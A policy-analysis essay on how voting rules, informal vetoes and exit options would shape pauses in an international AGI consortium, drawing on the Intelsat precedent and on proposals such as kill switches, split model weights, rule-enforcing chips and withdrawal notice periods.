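When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting.

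## What does the research predict for a vote to pause?

An informal veto matters only where other members could outvote the state with the most compute. They couldn't do so under the most detailed published design for an AI consortium, which the philosopher William MacAskill sets out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network.

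### Votes in the published designs

Governments in MacAskill's consortium would vote in proportion to their equity, meaning their share of the ownership.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% | Unclear |
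| On sale to other governments, companies and individuals | 23% | Only if a government buys |

Most decisions would take a simple majority. The other members could never hold more than 48 percent of the votes, so the United States could defeat any motion to pause by voting no. A state with a formal veto like this doesn't need to threaten to leave. The United States could also order a pause that every other member opposed.

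Major decisions would take two-thirds of the votes. If governments bought all the equity on sale, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, 14.7 points short, and would need the support of almost all the other founders or some of the buyers. But equity that companies buy carries no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, just above two-thirds. For this to happen, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points, or only 12 if the countries in the third row had no votes either.

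MacAskill's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition, so it might allow the United States to take major decisions alone.

Pausing isn't on the list of major decisions, which includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to enforce the agreement. A simple majority would therefore decide, which means the United States would. The exception is a pause required by the project's responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties further development to safety measures. Adopting the policy takes a supermajority. If changing it does too, which the draft doesn't specify, the other members could refuse to relax a rule that the United States had accepted but now regretted. This is the most likely way for the United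 States to face a pause it didn't want, and its ability to leave would then matter a great deal.

The design in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) deliberately concentrates votes so that other countries have real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs the rest. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and hopes that pooling resources would give the project enough of a lead to do it. Under this design, though, a pause depends on the United States wanting one.

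Belfield considered three voting systems for a joint project between the United States and its allies: consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contributions, as at the IMF. Belfield argues that all three "risk gridlock, or the US Government being outvoted", and therefore expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or withdraw. The United States would then hold the formal power and the allies would rely on the threat to leave, which reverses the usual positions. Belfield thinks the allies' best alternative, a rival project without the United States, would lack credibility because several of them depend on the US for defence.

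Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect something similar in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which concerns AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules agreed between states. If a major state had too few votes to block new rules, the others could slow down a type of chip that mainly that state used, or press it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. They add that states might accept majority rule if they couldn't tell which of them the others would outvote. That condition wouldn't hold for the United States, which has about 72 percent of recent AI compute.

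So a consortium with equal votes may never exist. One could arise if governments gave an existing body with equal votes the power to order a pause, or if members agreed on their rules before one of them pulled far ahead. An informal veto would matter most in such a consortium.

### How long a pause could the majority get?

Suppose a consortium has nine members with one vote each, and one member has most of the compute. The other eight want a 12-month pause. This example and its numbers are invented.

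The compute-rich member loses 1 unit of value from lost progress for each month of pause. If it leaves, it loses a fixed amount of value in partners, trade and reputation. It will accept a pause of up to 3 months if that amount is 3, or up to 9 months if it is 9, but only the member knows which is true.

Each month in which everyone pauses is worth 1 to the majority. If the compute-rich member leaves, the pause achieves nothing and the majority ends up worse off than before by 6.

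| The majority demands | If the member would accept 3 months | If the member would accept 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3 |
| 9 months | −6 | 9 |
| 12 months | −6 | −6 |

The majority has the votes for 12 months but should never use them, because the member would leave in either case. The choice is between 3 and 9. Let *q* be the probability that the member would accept only 3 months. Then demanding 9 months is worth, on average,

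9(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 9 − 15*q*.

Settling for 3 months is worth 3 for certain. Demanding 9 is better when 9 − 15*q* is greater than 3, or when *q* is below 0.4.

If the majority thinks *q* is 0.5, it settles for 3 months, a quarter of what it wanted, although half the time the member would have accepted 9. If it thinks *q* is 0.3, it demands 9 months, and the member leaves three times out of ten. So even a majority that calculates correctly will sometimes drive the member out. If the majority believes *q* is 0.3 when it is 0.6, it will demand 9 months and get 0 on average, instead of the 3 it could have had.

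The threshold is (*H* − *L*)/(*H* + *D*), where *H* is the longer demand, *L* is the shorter one and *D* is the loss if the member leaves. It falls as that loss grows, so it is lower when the pause depends more on the member. If departure left the majority no worse off than before, the threshold would be 0.67. If it set them back by the equivalent of 21 months, the threshold would be 0.2, and they could settle for 3 months even if they thought the member would probably accept 9.

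Like Voeten's superpower, the member can't prove its willingness to act just by declaring it. Paying to keep a complete set of data centres outside the consortium would be more convincing.

The majority might try to avoid the gamble by voting for a 3-month pause and then extending it 3 months at a time. At each extension, a member that would lose 3 by leaving would lose no more by staying, because it can't recover its earlier losses either way. But a member that foresaw the extensions would leave at the start, to lose 3 once rather than every 3 months. It would accept the first 3 months only if it had good reason to believe that the pause would end, so its decision depends on the rule for ending a pause as well as the rule for starting one.

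### Stop votes and permission votes

Suppose five members want pauses of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. A pause that begins with a stop vote lasts only while enough members support it, but a pause that needs a permission vote to end lasts until enough members want to resume. If all five obey the result, the pause lasts as follows.

| Votes needed | Stop vote | Permission vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 6 months | 6 months |
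| Four of five | 3 months | 9 months |
| All five | No pause | 12 months |

With a simple majority, what happens if the vote fails (the default) hardly matters, because the member in the middle decides either way. The more votes a decision needs, the more the default matters. Under unanimity, the member least worried about AI decides whether a vote to stop development passes, and the member most worried decides whether a vote to permit it passes. Lifting the whaling moratorium takes a three-quarters vote, which helps explain why it has lasted.

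Several proposals use permission votes for at least part of the process. Under *Article IV* of a draft treaty on superintelligence, a state that discovers an oversized training run must halt it, and the run can resume only if the treaty's agency approves. Exceptions for particular activities need a two-thirds vote of the agency's executive council. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends letting any worried staff member trigger a short halt and requiring more senior approval for longer ones. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to convince the board that resuming was acceptably safe. That proposal concerns a project under US law, but a consortium could adopt the same procedure.

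Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which chips would lock down unless states renewed the rules on them every few months. If every major state had to sign each renewal, any of them could demand concessions by threatening to let the rules expire. To prevent this, they propose letting a majority extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. They also consider keeping the veto on purpose, so that AI research could go ahead only with the consent of all the major powers.

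Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes close to this with two states. The United States and China would limit how capable AI could become and raise the limit together, while other countries joined as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in the words of *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If either refused to raise the limit, the limit would presumably stay where it was, but the plan doesn't explain how the two would settle such a dispute. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no decision procedures, although it gives each side a way to destroy the other's compute if it accepts losing its own. The outcome of a disagreement would then depend on what each side could do without the other.

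A permission vote changes who has to assemble a majority, but members keep their data centres. In the nine-member example, the compute-rich member could still leave if a pause would cause it a greater loss than leaving. It might accept a slightly longer pause, because resuming without permission openly breaks the agreement, while under a stop vote it can lawfully continue until the others assemble a majority. If the open breach raised its loss from leaving from 3 to 5, it would accept a pause of 5 months instead of 3.

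A permission vote that makes a pause hard to end also makes membership less attractive to the state that would lose most from a long pause. That state would foresee this before joining, so the consortium would probably have to offer it more influence or a fixed end date. Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years unless the parties agree on conditions for what follows or extend it for two more. Under that rule, a state that wanted to resume would only have to refuse the conditions and the extension.

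### When two members could each leave

If a consortium included both the United States and China, two members could carry on alone, and either might leave if the other did. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that a real pause would need several leading labs "in multiple countries, agreeing to stop under the same conditions". A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says withdrawal should be difficult, partly because other states might follow one that left.

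Suppose that each of the two compute-rich members has a 0.3 chance of accepting only 3 months, and that the chances are independent. With only one such member, the majority would demand 9 months, because 0.3 is below the 0.4 threshold. With two, the chance that both would accept 9 months is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. That leaves a 0.51 chance that at least one would leave and take the other with it, so the majority should settle for 3 months for everybody, the shortest pause that either member might insist on.

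Linked exits also have an opposite effect, because they make leaving less rewarding. A country that ignores an oil cap gains while the others obey it, but a state that left an AI pause would gain no head start if its rival restarted the next day. Each state might therefore accept a longer pause if it were sure that the other would respond at once, which requires each to notice quickly when the other restarts.

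Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this condition changes during a pause. A leader and a follower six months behind both stop, and each pays to monitor the other. If the follower started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because four-fifths of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain to draw on as the gap closes. The leader therefore has up to a year to discover the cheating and respond.

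But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheated could catch up. After 24 months, catching up would take only 5.7 months. A shorter warning requires more monitoring, and once catching up would take less than about 6.9 months, the burden of deterring a secret advance exceeds the value of the pause to the two countries. In Gan's main example, this happens in month 19.

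| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides do verified safety research during the pause | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |

In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So evenly matched rivals would find a pause harder to sustain. Most of the inputs are assumptions or come from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan holds constant the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. The months are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The more useful result is that a pause gets harder to sustain as compute grows, even if nobody's preferences change. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome, so the two sides might not choose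 a pause even if a workable one is possible.

### If the member with the compute is afraid too

The nine-member example treats a pause as a pure loss to the compute-rich member. If that member also feared a catastrophe, it would gain less by carrying on. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple way to calculate how much fear would be enough. Let remaining in the agreement be worth 1 to a state, let winning an unrestricted race be worth *W*, and let both losing the race and a catastrophe be worth 0. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the state that leaves first would otherwise win with probability *w*, then leaving is worth

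*W* × (1 − *d*) × *w*,

and the state stays if this is below 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 (*W*) and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent (*d*), a state stays unless its chance of winning is above about 74 percent. A compute-rich member might put its chance at 80 percent. It would then leave, because leaving would be worth 1.08 and staying 1. It would stay if it came to believe that the risk of catastrophe was above 16.7 percent, or above 37.5 percent if it thought winning was worth 2 instead of 1.5.

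The formula sets the value of losing to 0, but as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a state would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI, so leaving could be somewhat more tempting than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that leaving starts a race. A government that thought its rivals would stay paused might believe that its own developers were careful enough to continue safely. A government that fears AI in general may want a pause, but it will accept one for itself only if it also fears what its own companies are building.

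*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they fear it much less, and especially if they are nearly level, both race. Between these extremes, in some cases each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In others, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader has room to be cautious and the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

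This last result casts doubt on the assumption that the member with the most compute would be the one to object. A leader with a comfortable advantage may accept a pause that the second-strongest member refuses. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the outcome depends on how large the lead is and how much each state thinks it would suffer from losing control of AI.

There is some evidence of shared fear among developers. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said AI development needed to slow down. But their proposals depended on rivals slowing down too, and President Trump pushed back because his administration didn't want to lose the American lead over China. In a consortium, the US government would cast the vote, not the companies.

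### If only the compute-rich member wants to pause

The compute-rich member can stop without a majority. If it has its own data centres, it can shut them down, which would halt most of the world's frontier development. The vote decides only whether the other members stop too. In Gan's main example, a leader that stopped alone would have 12 months before the follower caught up, so it could pause for several months without losing first place.

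A member that supplies compute could also threaten to leave unless the others paused. If the others value continuing with its compute at 10, pausing with it at 6, and continuing without it at 4, they would agree to pause even though they have the votes to continue. The threat would push a pause through, as Voeten's superpower pushes through an intervention. It would work only if the others needed the member's compute and the member could take it away. If the chips were in other countries under joint ownership, leaving might not stop the others from using them.

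A small member that wants a pause has much less power because its departure would hardly affect the work. It can only persuade other members, form a majority or, if it is a supplier such as the Netherlands, withhold something the others need.

### Predictions and reasons to doubt them

These arguments lead to four predictions for a consortium whose other members have enough votes to order a pause. Nobody has been able to test them, because no such consortium exists.

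*Pauses will be short.* Their length should be closer to what the least willing compute-rich member would accept than to what the median member wants. Researchers could check this by comparing the first proposal for a pause with the version members adopt, and both with what each government said in private.

Some of the most careful plans assume long pauses, which is the best reason to doubt this prediction. But a long pause would count against it only if the state with the most compute had opposed the pause. Plan A's pause lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040, after an agreement in 2029. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's designers estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent, and the agreement would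 have roughly even odds of surviving until the planned restart in 2040. Those odds are much better than the nine-member example suggests, but Plan A assumes that the two compute-rich states both want the deal, so it lacks the conflict on which the prediction depends.

A permission vote could also turn a short pause into a long one. Once the members had stopped, a state that wanted to resume might not get the votes it needed, and it might judge the consequences of an open breach too severe. *Introducing Plan A* raises the opposite concern, that an agreement that goes too slowly will fall apart, and cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years".

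*The compute-rich member will seldom lose a recorded vote on a pause.* If the others expect it to leave, they will probably soften or drop the proposal before voting. Evidence of its influence would then be in the drafts, where stronger versions should disappear after private talks.

Members may hold the vote anyway. Governments with little compute might want to show voters at home that they had tried, or to embarrass the compute-rich member if it refused. If that member often lost recorded votes, as the United States has at the World Bank, this would suggest that the others didn't expect it to leave or didn't care enough about the result to avoid a vote. Few defeats would be weaker evidence of informal veto power, since the members could simply have agreed.

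*The conditions for pausing will be vague.* Members who disagree about when AI becomes too dangerous can all sign a promise to stop if the risk becomes "unacceptable", since each can argue later that it hasn't. A state that might want to continue has particular reason to want such wording. Finke reviewed major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none gave precise criteria for when its purpose was complete and the treaty should end. Several let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

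Finke also found a technical reason for vagueness, unrelated to power. The conditions that best capture whether AI has become safe, such as progress in safety research, are hard to verify, while the easiest to verify, such as a fixed date, are poor indicators of safety. Vague wording would therefore be weak evidence of an informal veto. The treaties Finke reviewed can also be very exact about what they limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited the size of ships and their guns. Compute can also be counted, and MacAskill's draft would forbid members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without approval.

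Because a pause could be extended repeatedly, the compute-rich member should want vague conditions for starting one, which it can dispute, and an exact end date, which the others can't postpone. An agreement with an exact trigger and an open-ended pause would suggest that this member had less influence than the theory implies, or that it wanted the pause.

*Pauses will break down when members misjudge one another.* In the example, the majority loses the compute-rich member by demanding a 9-month pause from a state that would accept only 3 months. Documents or interviews should later show that the majority thought the threat to leave was probably empty. A breakdown would contradict this explanation if everyone had expected the member to leave and the majority had voted for the long pause anyway.

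Members of a consortium would work together and might know one another's resources well, which should make mistakes rarer. But inspectors can count a state's chips more easily than they can discover whether its government is willing to use them alone. The stronger objection is that pauses can fail without any misjudgment. A new government might oppose the pause, as the second Trump administration opposed membership of the WHO. Or the majority's voters might reject any pause short enough for the other side to accept, leaving no pause that both sides preferred to a break-up.

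Gan's model gives a third reason: cooperation becomes unsustainable as compute grows, even when both sides know everything relevant about each other. Timing could help distinguish these explanations. If a majority demanded too much, the compute-rich member should leave soon after the vote, while most of the pause is still ahead. If growing compute were the cause, the pause should hold at first and weaken later, with more disputes over inspections before any member left.

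## Can a consortium be built so that no member can carry on alone?

The predictions about pauses take each member's outside option as given. The founders of a consortium could instead try to design it so that leaving is worth little, even to the member with the most compute. Several proposals start from Intelsat, in which one country had nearly all the technology and still shared control of it.

### Intelsat's two bargains

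In 1964 the United States could have built a global satellite network by itself. Comsat, a private company Congress had set up for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before other governments had signed anything. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but knew they lacked the technology. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they put little pressure on the United States to share, but it had its own reasons to. It wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and imposing a network on others would have served those aims badly. It also needed ground stations on foreign soil, and radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote.

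The members made a temporary agreement in 1964 and replaced it with a permanent one that took effect in 1973.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of the votes | About 60 percent, and never less than about half | At most 40 percent |
| Important decisions | The United States plus 12.5 percent of the votes | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
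| Management | Comsat | Intelsat itself, by 1979 |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consulting the other members |

Under the first agreement the United States had a formal veto but couldn't take important decisions alone. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent of the votes, too few to meet the requirement for additional support, so the United States also needed some votes from Europe. If talks about budgets, contracts or launches were still stuck after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, and the United States could go ahead with those three. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

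Europe accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position in the next negotiation. The United States was willing to lose influence later because the decisions it cared about most, such as the type of satellite, came early. By the time the permanent agreement took effect, Intelsat already covered the world. The 1973 rules then prevented the United States from blocking a decision alone, since the other governors could pass it if nearly all of them agreed.

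### Symphonie and the route around Intelsat

France and West Germany had been developing two communications satellites, called Symphonie, since 1967. They planned to launch the satellites on a European rocket, Europa, but it failed repeatedly, so they turned to the United States. It agreed to launch the satellites if the two countries used them only for experiments and didn't sell services in competition with Intelsat. The satellites were launched in December 1974 and August 1975.

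The 1973 agreement alone would not have forced that condition on France and Germany, because it only required members to consult the others about interference and economic harm, and the others could only make recommendations. American control of launches protected Intelsat more than the agreement did.

It also gave European governments a reason to end their dependence. In 1973 they agreed to develop a new rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and in 1983 launched the first satellite for Eutelsat, Europe's regional system. France also wanted a launcher for industrial and military reasons, so the Symphonie condition probably strengthened an existing case for Ariane. Still, withholding launches held back a European rival for only about a decade.

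The United States itself then encouraged competition with Intelsat. American companies applied to run private international satellites, and in November 1984 President Reagan decided that such systems were in the national interest. The government at first kept them off the public telephone network, which protected Intelsat's main business. PanAmSat was the first of the companies to launch a satellite, on an Ariane rocket in 1988.

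In the 1990s Intelsat also lost telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to pay for influence in developing countries, and other rich members also lost interest. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

Intelsat had more than 140 members by the end, so departures did not cause its breakup. By leaving, members would have lost cheap service, a return on their investment and access to technical information, and they could use its competitors without leaving. Governments that built up their own reserves similarly stayed in the IMF but relied on it less.

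Intelsat's rules limited how the United States could vote, but the country kept its rockets, its satellite makers and its separate military systems, so it could have carried on alone at any time. The AI proposals go further because they would also limit what a member could do with the hardware.

### Data centres in several countries

In the consortium that MacAskill designed for Forethought, half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. A US government that seized everything on its territory would then get only half of it.

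If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, losing half of it would set the United States back by about nine months of growth. That would hurt, but China has stayed within months of the frontier with about a seventh of American compute. American companies would also still have large data centres for running models and for other services. Members would promise not to train frontier models outside the project, but a government that was already breaking its promises could use those data centres for training.

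The main objection to this tool is therefore that the host state controls the land under the data centres. Putting more of them abroad would reduce what the United States could seize, but it would give every other host state something to seize. It would also make the project slower and more expensive, because electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the United States.

### Kill switches

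MacAskill proposes letting the leaders of all nine founding countries shut down the data centres, to guard against the United States taking full control after creating AGI. If the other countries could disable the data centres, the United States would have little to gain from seizing them.

Imperfect switches could still deter the host from leaving. Suppose, in invented units, that staying is worth 10 to the host and leaving with working data centres is worth 12. If the others can disable the centres with probability *k*, leaving is worth 12(1 − *k*), which is less than 10 once *k* is above about 17 percent. But if the host expected a decisive advantage and valued leaving at 50, *k* would have to be above 80 percent. The switches are therefore least likely to deter a host that expects a decisive advantage, which is the case they are meant for.

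The threat to use the switches would be credible if each one shut down a single site, since the other founders would already have lost the seized sites. If a switch shut down the whole project, the other founders would also have to give up their own half. The host would have physical control of its sites and could look for ways to disconnect the switch. MacAskill doesn't explain how to prevent this.

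The opposite risk is that one founder could halt everything. The United States could vote down a motion to pause under MacAskill's rules, but New Zealand could force a pause by using its switch. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2 percent chance each year of using the switch for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. If the chances are independent, at least one founder will do so about one year in six. If it took two founders to shut down the project, the risk would fall to about 1.3 percent a year. Requiring two would weaken the protection against seizure only slightly, because eight other founders would still have switches, but would weaken it much more if the United States could persuade most of them not to act.

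### Splitting the model weights

A host that lost its data centres might still have the project's best model. MacAskill therefore proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, if this is technically feasible. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to unlock them.

Cryptographers have known how to share a key like this since 1979. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one point on the line. Any number of lines pass through a single point, so one person learns nothing about the secret. Two people can draw the line and find the secret. If the designers use a curve that takes six points to determine, any six founders can recover the key, but no smaller group can.

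A state that left would need help from five others to use the model. Six founders could also unlock the weights without the United States and run the model on the half of the compute outside it. Any four founders could keep a model locked. Each founder would thus have one permission vote over each release of the key, whatever its share of the equity. The draft treaty in the same proposal would divide the compute but mentions neither the switches nor the split weights.

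Splitting the key protects a model best while it is in storage. The data centres have to decrypt the model to run or train it, and a host might be able to copy it then. According to Aarne and Petrie's analysis of rule-enforcing chips, one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

A host that left could also rebuild the model. It would have half the project's compute and perhaps the staff of the American company that developed the model, since MacAskill proposes contracting the work out to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Splitting the weights would keep the host from using the existing model, but would probably only delay its next one. The delay could still give the other members time to respond.

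### Chips that obey joint rules

Aarne and Petrie propose to build the restrictions into the chips. A small security processor in a tamper-resistant case on each AI chip would block any computation that broke its rules. For example, it might keep the chip out of training runs above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. The factory that assembled the chip would install certain states' public keys, and the processor would then accept new rules only with those states' cryptographic signatures.

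A member that left the consortium would keep its chips, but the rules would still apply to them. None of the other tools works like this. No member could leave suddenly, because none could change the rules alone.

A member could still leave gradually by making chips without the restrictions. No state can currently make frontier chips alone, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could deliberately keep production divided between them. The Symphonie case indicates that this division might not last, since a state that wants independence may develop the part of production it lacks.

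Chips that already exist are also a problem. Even if every new chip carried the rules from today on, the old chips' share of the stock would fall only as fast as in the earlier example of a chip cutoff, and would still be 40 percent after a year. A state with many old chips could carry on with those for the first year or two.

Members would also have to decide whose signatures count. They could name a few major states or blocs as approvers and require all of them to sign, or require a fixed share of votes from a larger group. If a rule change needed 67 of 100 votes, a state would need 34 to block it alone.

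Voting makes the rules easier to tighten when a new danger appears, and lets a large majority restrain a single powerful state. Requiring every approver to sign makes the rules hard to abuse, but the approver least worried about AI then decides how strict the rules are. Each additional approver adds protection against abuse but also makes it more likely that one will reject a necessary rule. Small states might act jointly as one approver.

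The theory of informal vetoes suggests that major states have another reason to want to be approvers, besides the fear of hostile rules that Aarne and Petrie describe. An informal veto depends on a state's ability to ignore a vote it loses, and a strong state would no longer have that ability if the chips enforced the result. It would therefore want a formal veto in return, and a consortium with the strongest enforcement might have the most cautious rules about when to use that enforcement.

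Aarne and Petrie also consider a less restrictive fallback, in which chips would still allow small computations after their rules expired. States might then accept majority voting more readily, since losing a vote wouldn't shut down their hospitals or banks. But Aarne and Petrie still doubt that major states would accept being indefinitely unable to do frontier research.

Secure chips would need extensive inspection. Under one proposal, inspectors would examine one in every thousand finished chips in detail. They would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips and would almost certainly catch a batch of 10,000. This would make it hard to assemble a secret cluster for frontier training, but would do little to stop someone from slipping through the few chips needed to steal a model.

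The most serious objection is that one state might find a flaw that no other state knows about. It could then free its own chips and refuse to sign new rules while everyone else's chips remained restricted. If the agreement used the chips only to prove what members were doing, the others could restart as soon as they detected a violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules, provided that the inspections were reliable. If they are right, trying to prevent members from leaving could be riskier than only making sure that the others notice when they do.

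### Notice periods and forfeited shares

A treaty can also delay or penalise withdrawal. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, so it is open to legal dispute whether members could leave. But a state prepared to seize a data centre might act before that dispute was settled.

Finke would allow withdrawal with four months' notice. The exit terms of other treaties that limit weapons or pollution vary widely.

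| Agreement | Notice | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months, after an initial 3 years | United States, 2020 and 2026 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |

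Most of the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) required longer notice of withdrawal than the four months Finke proposes. Finke chose that period with an outsider's data centre in mind, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Finke's notice period is too short if the main danger is a member with its own data centres. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports Koremenos's finding that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when members are tempted to break them. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that long notice should discourage sudden opportunism, because a state that has to keep obeying for a year gains less by leaving.

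In the nine-member example from the previous section, the compute-rich member lost 1 for each month of pause and 3 by leaving, so it would accept a pause of up to 3 months. If it had to stay paused for a four-month notice period, leaving would make it lose 4 more, and it would accept a pause of up to 7 months.

But the member could also restart without waiting. Suppose this open breach would lose it 5. It would then accept no pause longer than 5 months, and extending the notice period beyond two months would make no difference. Longer notice helps only until breaking the treaty becomes more attractive than leaving it lawfully.

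A state can also give notice of withdrawal before it needs to leave. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still don't recognize the withdrawal. An AI treaty would need a rule that a state that suspends its withdrawal must give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

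A long wait before withdrawal takes effect can outlast the government that wants to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The next administration rejoined within months. A wait that long would do little for a pause lasting a year.

A consortium could also make members forfeit their shares if they leave. Huysmans and Crombez list penalties and notice periods as typical exit conditions. MacAskill's draft treaty does not take a departing member's shares, but countries that train frontier models without permission lose their part of the profits and the right to trade in AI products.

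Forfeiture would deter the United States less than its 52 percent equity share suggests. The United States would have paid about 52 percent of the project's capital, and 50 percent of the compute would be on its territory. If each state kept what it hosted, the United States would lose its claim on profits from the other half but keep all the profits from its own. The penalty would be much larger if the United States had invested mostly in data centres abroad, but the US government would be unlikely to agree to that.

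### Why weaker states want a way out

Making it harder to leave would also affect the members with the fewest votes. Under MacAskill's voting rules, the United States could win most decisions alone, so its allies would need some protection against decisions that harmed them.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans model this problem in *Insuring the weak*. A strong group of states has the votes to adopt policies that benefit it and harm a weak group. Suppose the original agreement is worth 3 to the weak group. Leaving is worth 0 if the weak group has a legal right to leave, but without that right it would lose 2.

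| The weak group has | Harm the strong group can impose | What membership is worth to the weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a veto nor an exit right | 5 | −2 |
| A free exit right | 3 | 0 |
| A veto | 0 | 3 |

A weak state that foresaw this would refuse to join without one of the two rights. The strong group prefers to grant an exit right, which lets it keep most of its freedom to change policy. This fits the pattern described at the start, that exit clauses are most common where votes are weighted. Poland withdrew from the IMF in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965, and none of them was a large shareholder.

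The model has an exception for a state that would gain a lot by leaving while the others remained bound. Such a state needs no exit clause, because the others already have to treat it well to keep it. In an AI consortium, this is the member with the most compute. A small member can't build frontier AI alone, so it depends on the clause. A treaty that banned withdrawal to keep the United States in might therefore scare off the Netherlands or South Korea, whose help it would need to control the chip supply.

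The consortium could let small members leave freely and penalize large ones for leaving. Daßler and colleagues suggest special exit penalties for powerful members, along with vetoes or posts to compensate them for losing influence. For an AI pause, a penalty would keep the United States in the consortium, but if it got a veto in return, it could block the pause.

### Who has to agree first

The founding agreement would have to include all of these tools, or members would have to add them later with the consent of the states the tools restrict. While negotiating that agreement, the United States would still have all of its own data centres, companies and models. It would join only if the consortium was worth more to it than going alone, and the tools would be meant to take away its ability to go alone.

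The United States could still have reasons to accept restrictions. Without them, allies might hold back money, researchers or chip-making equipment for fear that it would take everything and leave. Suppose going alone is worth 10 to the United States, a consortium without restrictions is worth 11 because its allies are cautious, and one with restrictions is worth 13 because they contribute fully. Let *v* be the value it places on being free to leave, which is added to the first two figures. If *v* were below 2, it would prefer the restrictions. If *v* were between 2 and 3, it would prefer a consortium without them but would accept them if its allies refused to join otherwise. Above 3, it would go alone rather than accept them.

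Allies can therefore affect the result by insisting on the restrictions together and by controlling things the United States can't easily replace. The United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, particularly on TSMC and ASML. This gives them bargaining power that Europe lacked in 1964.

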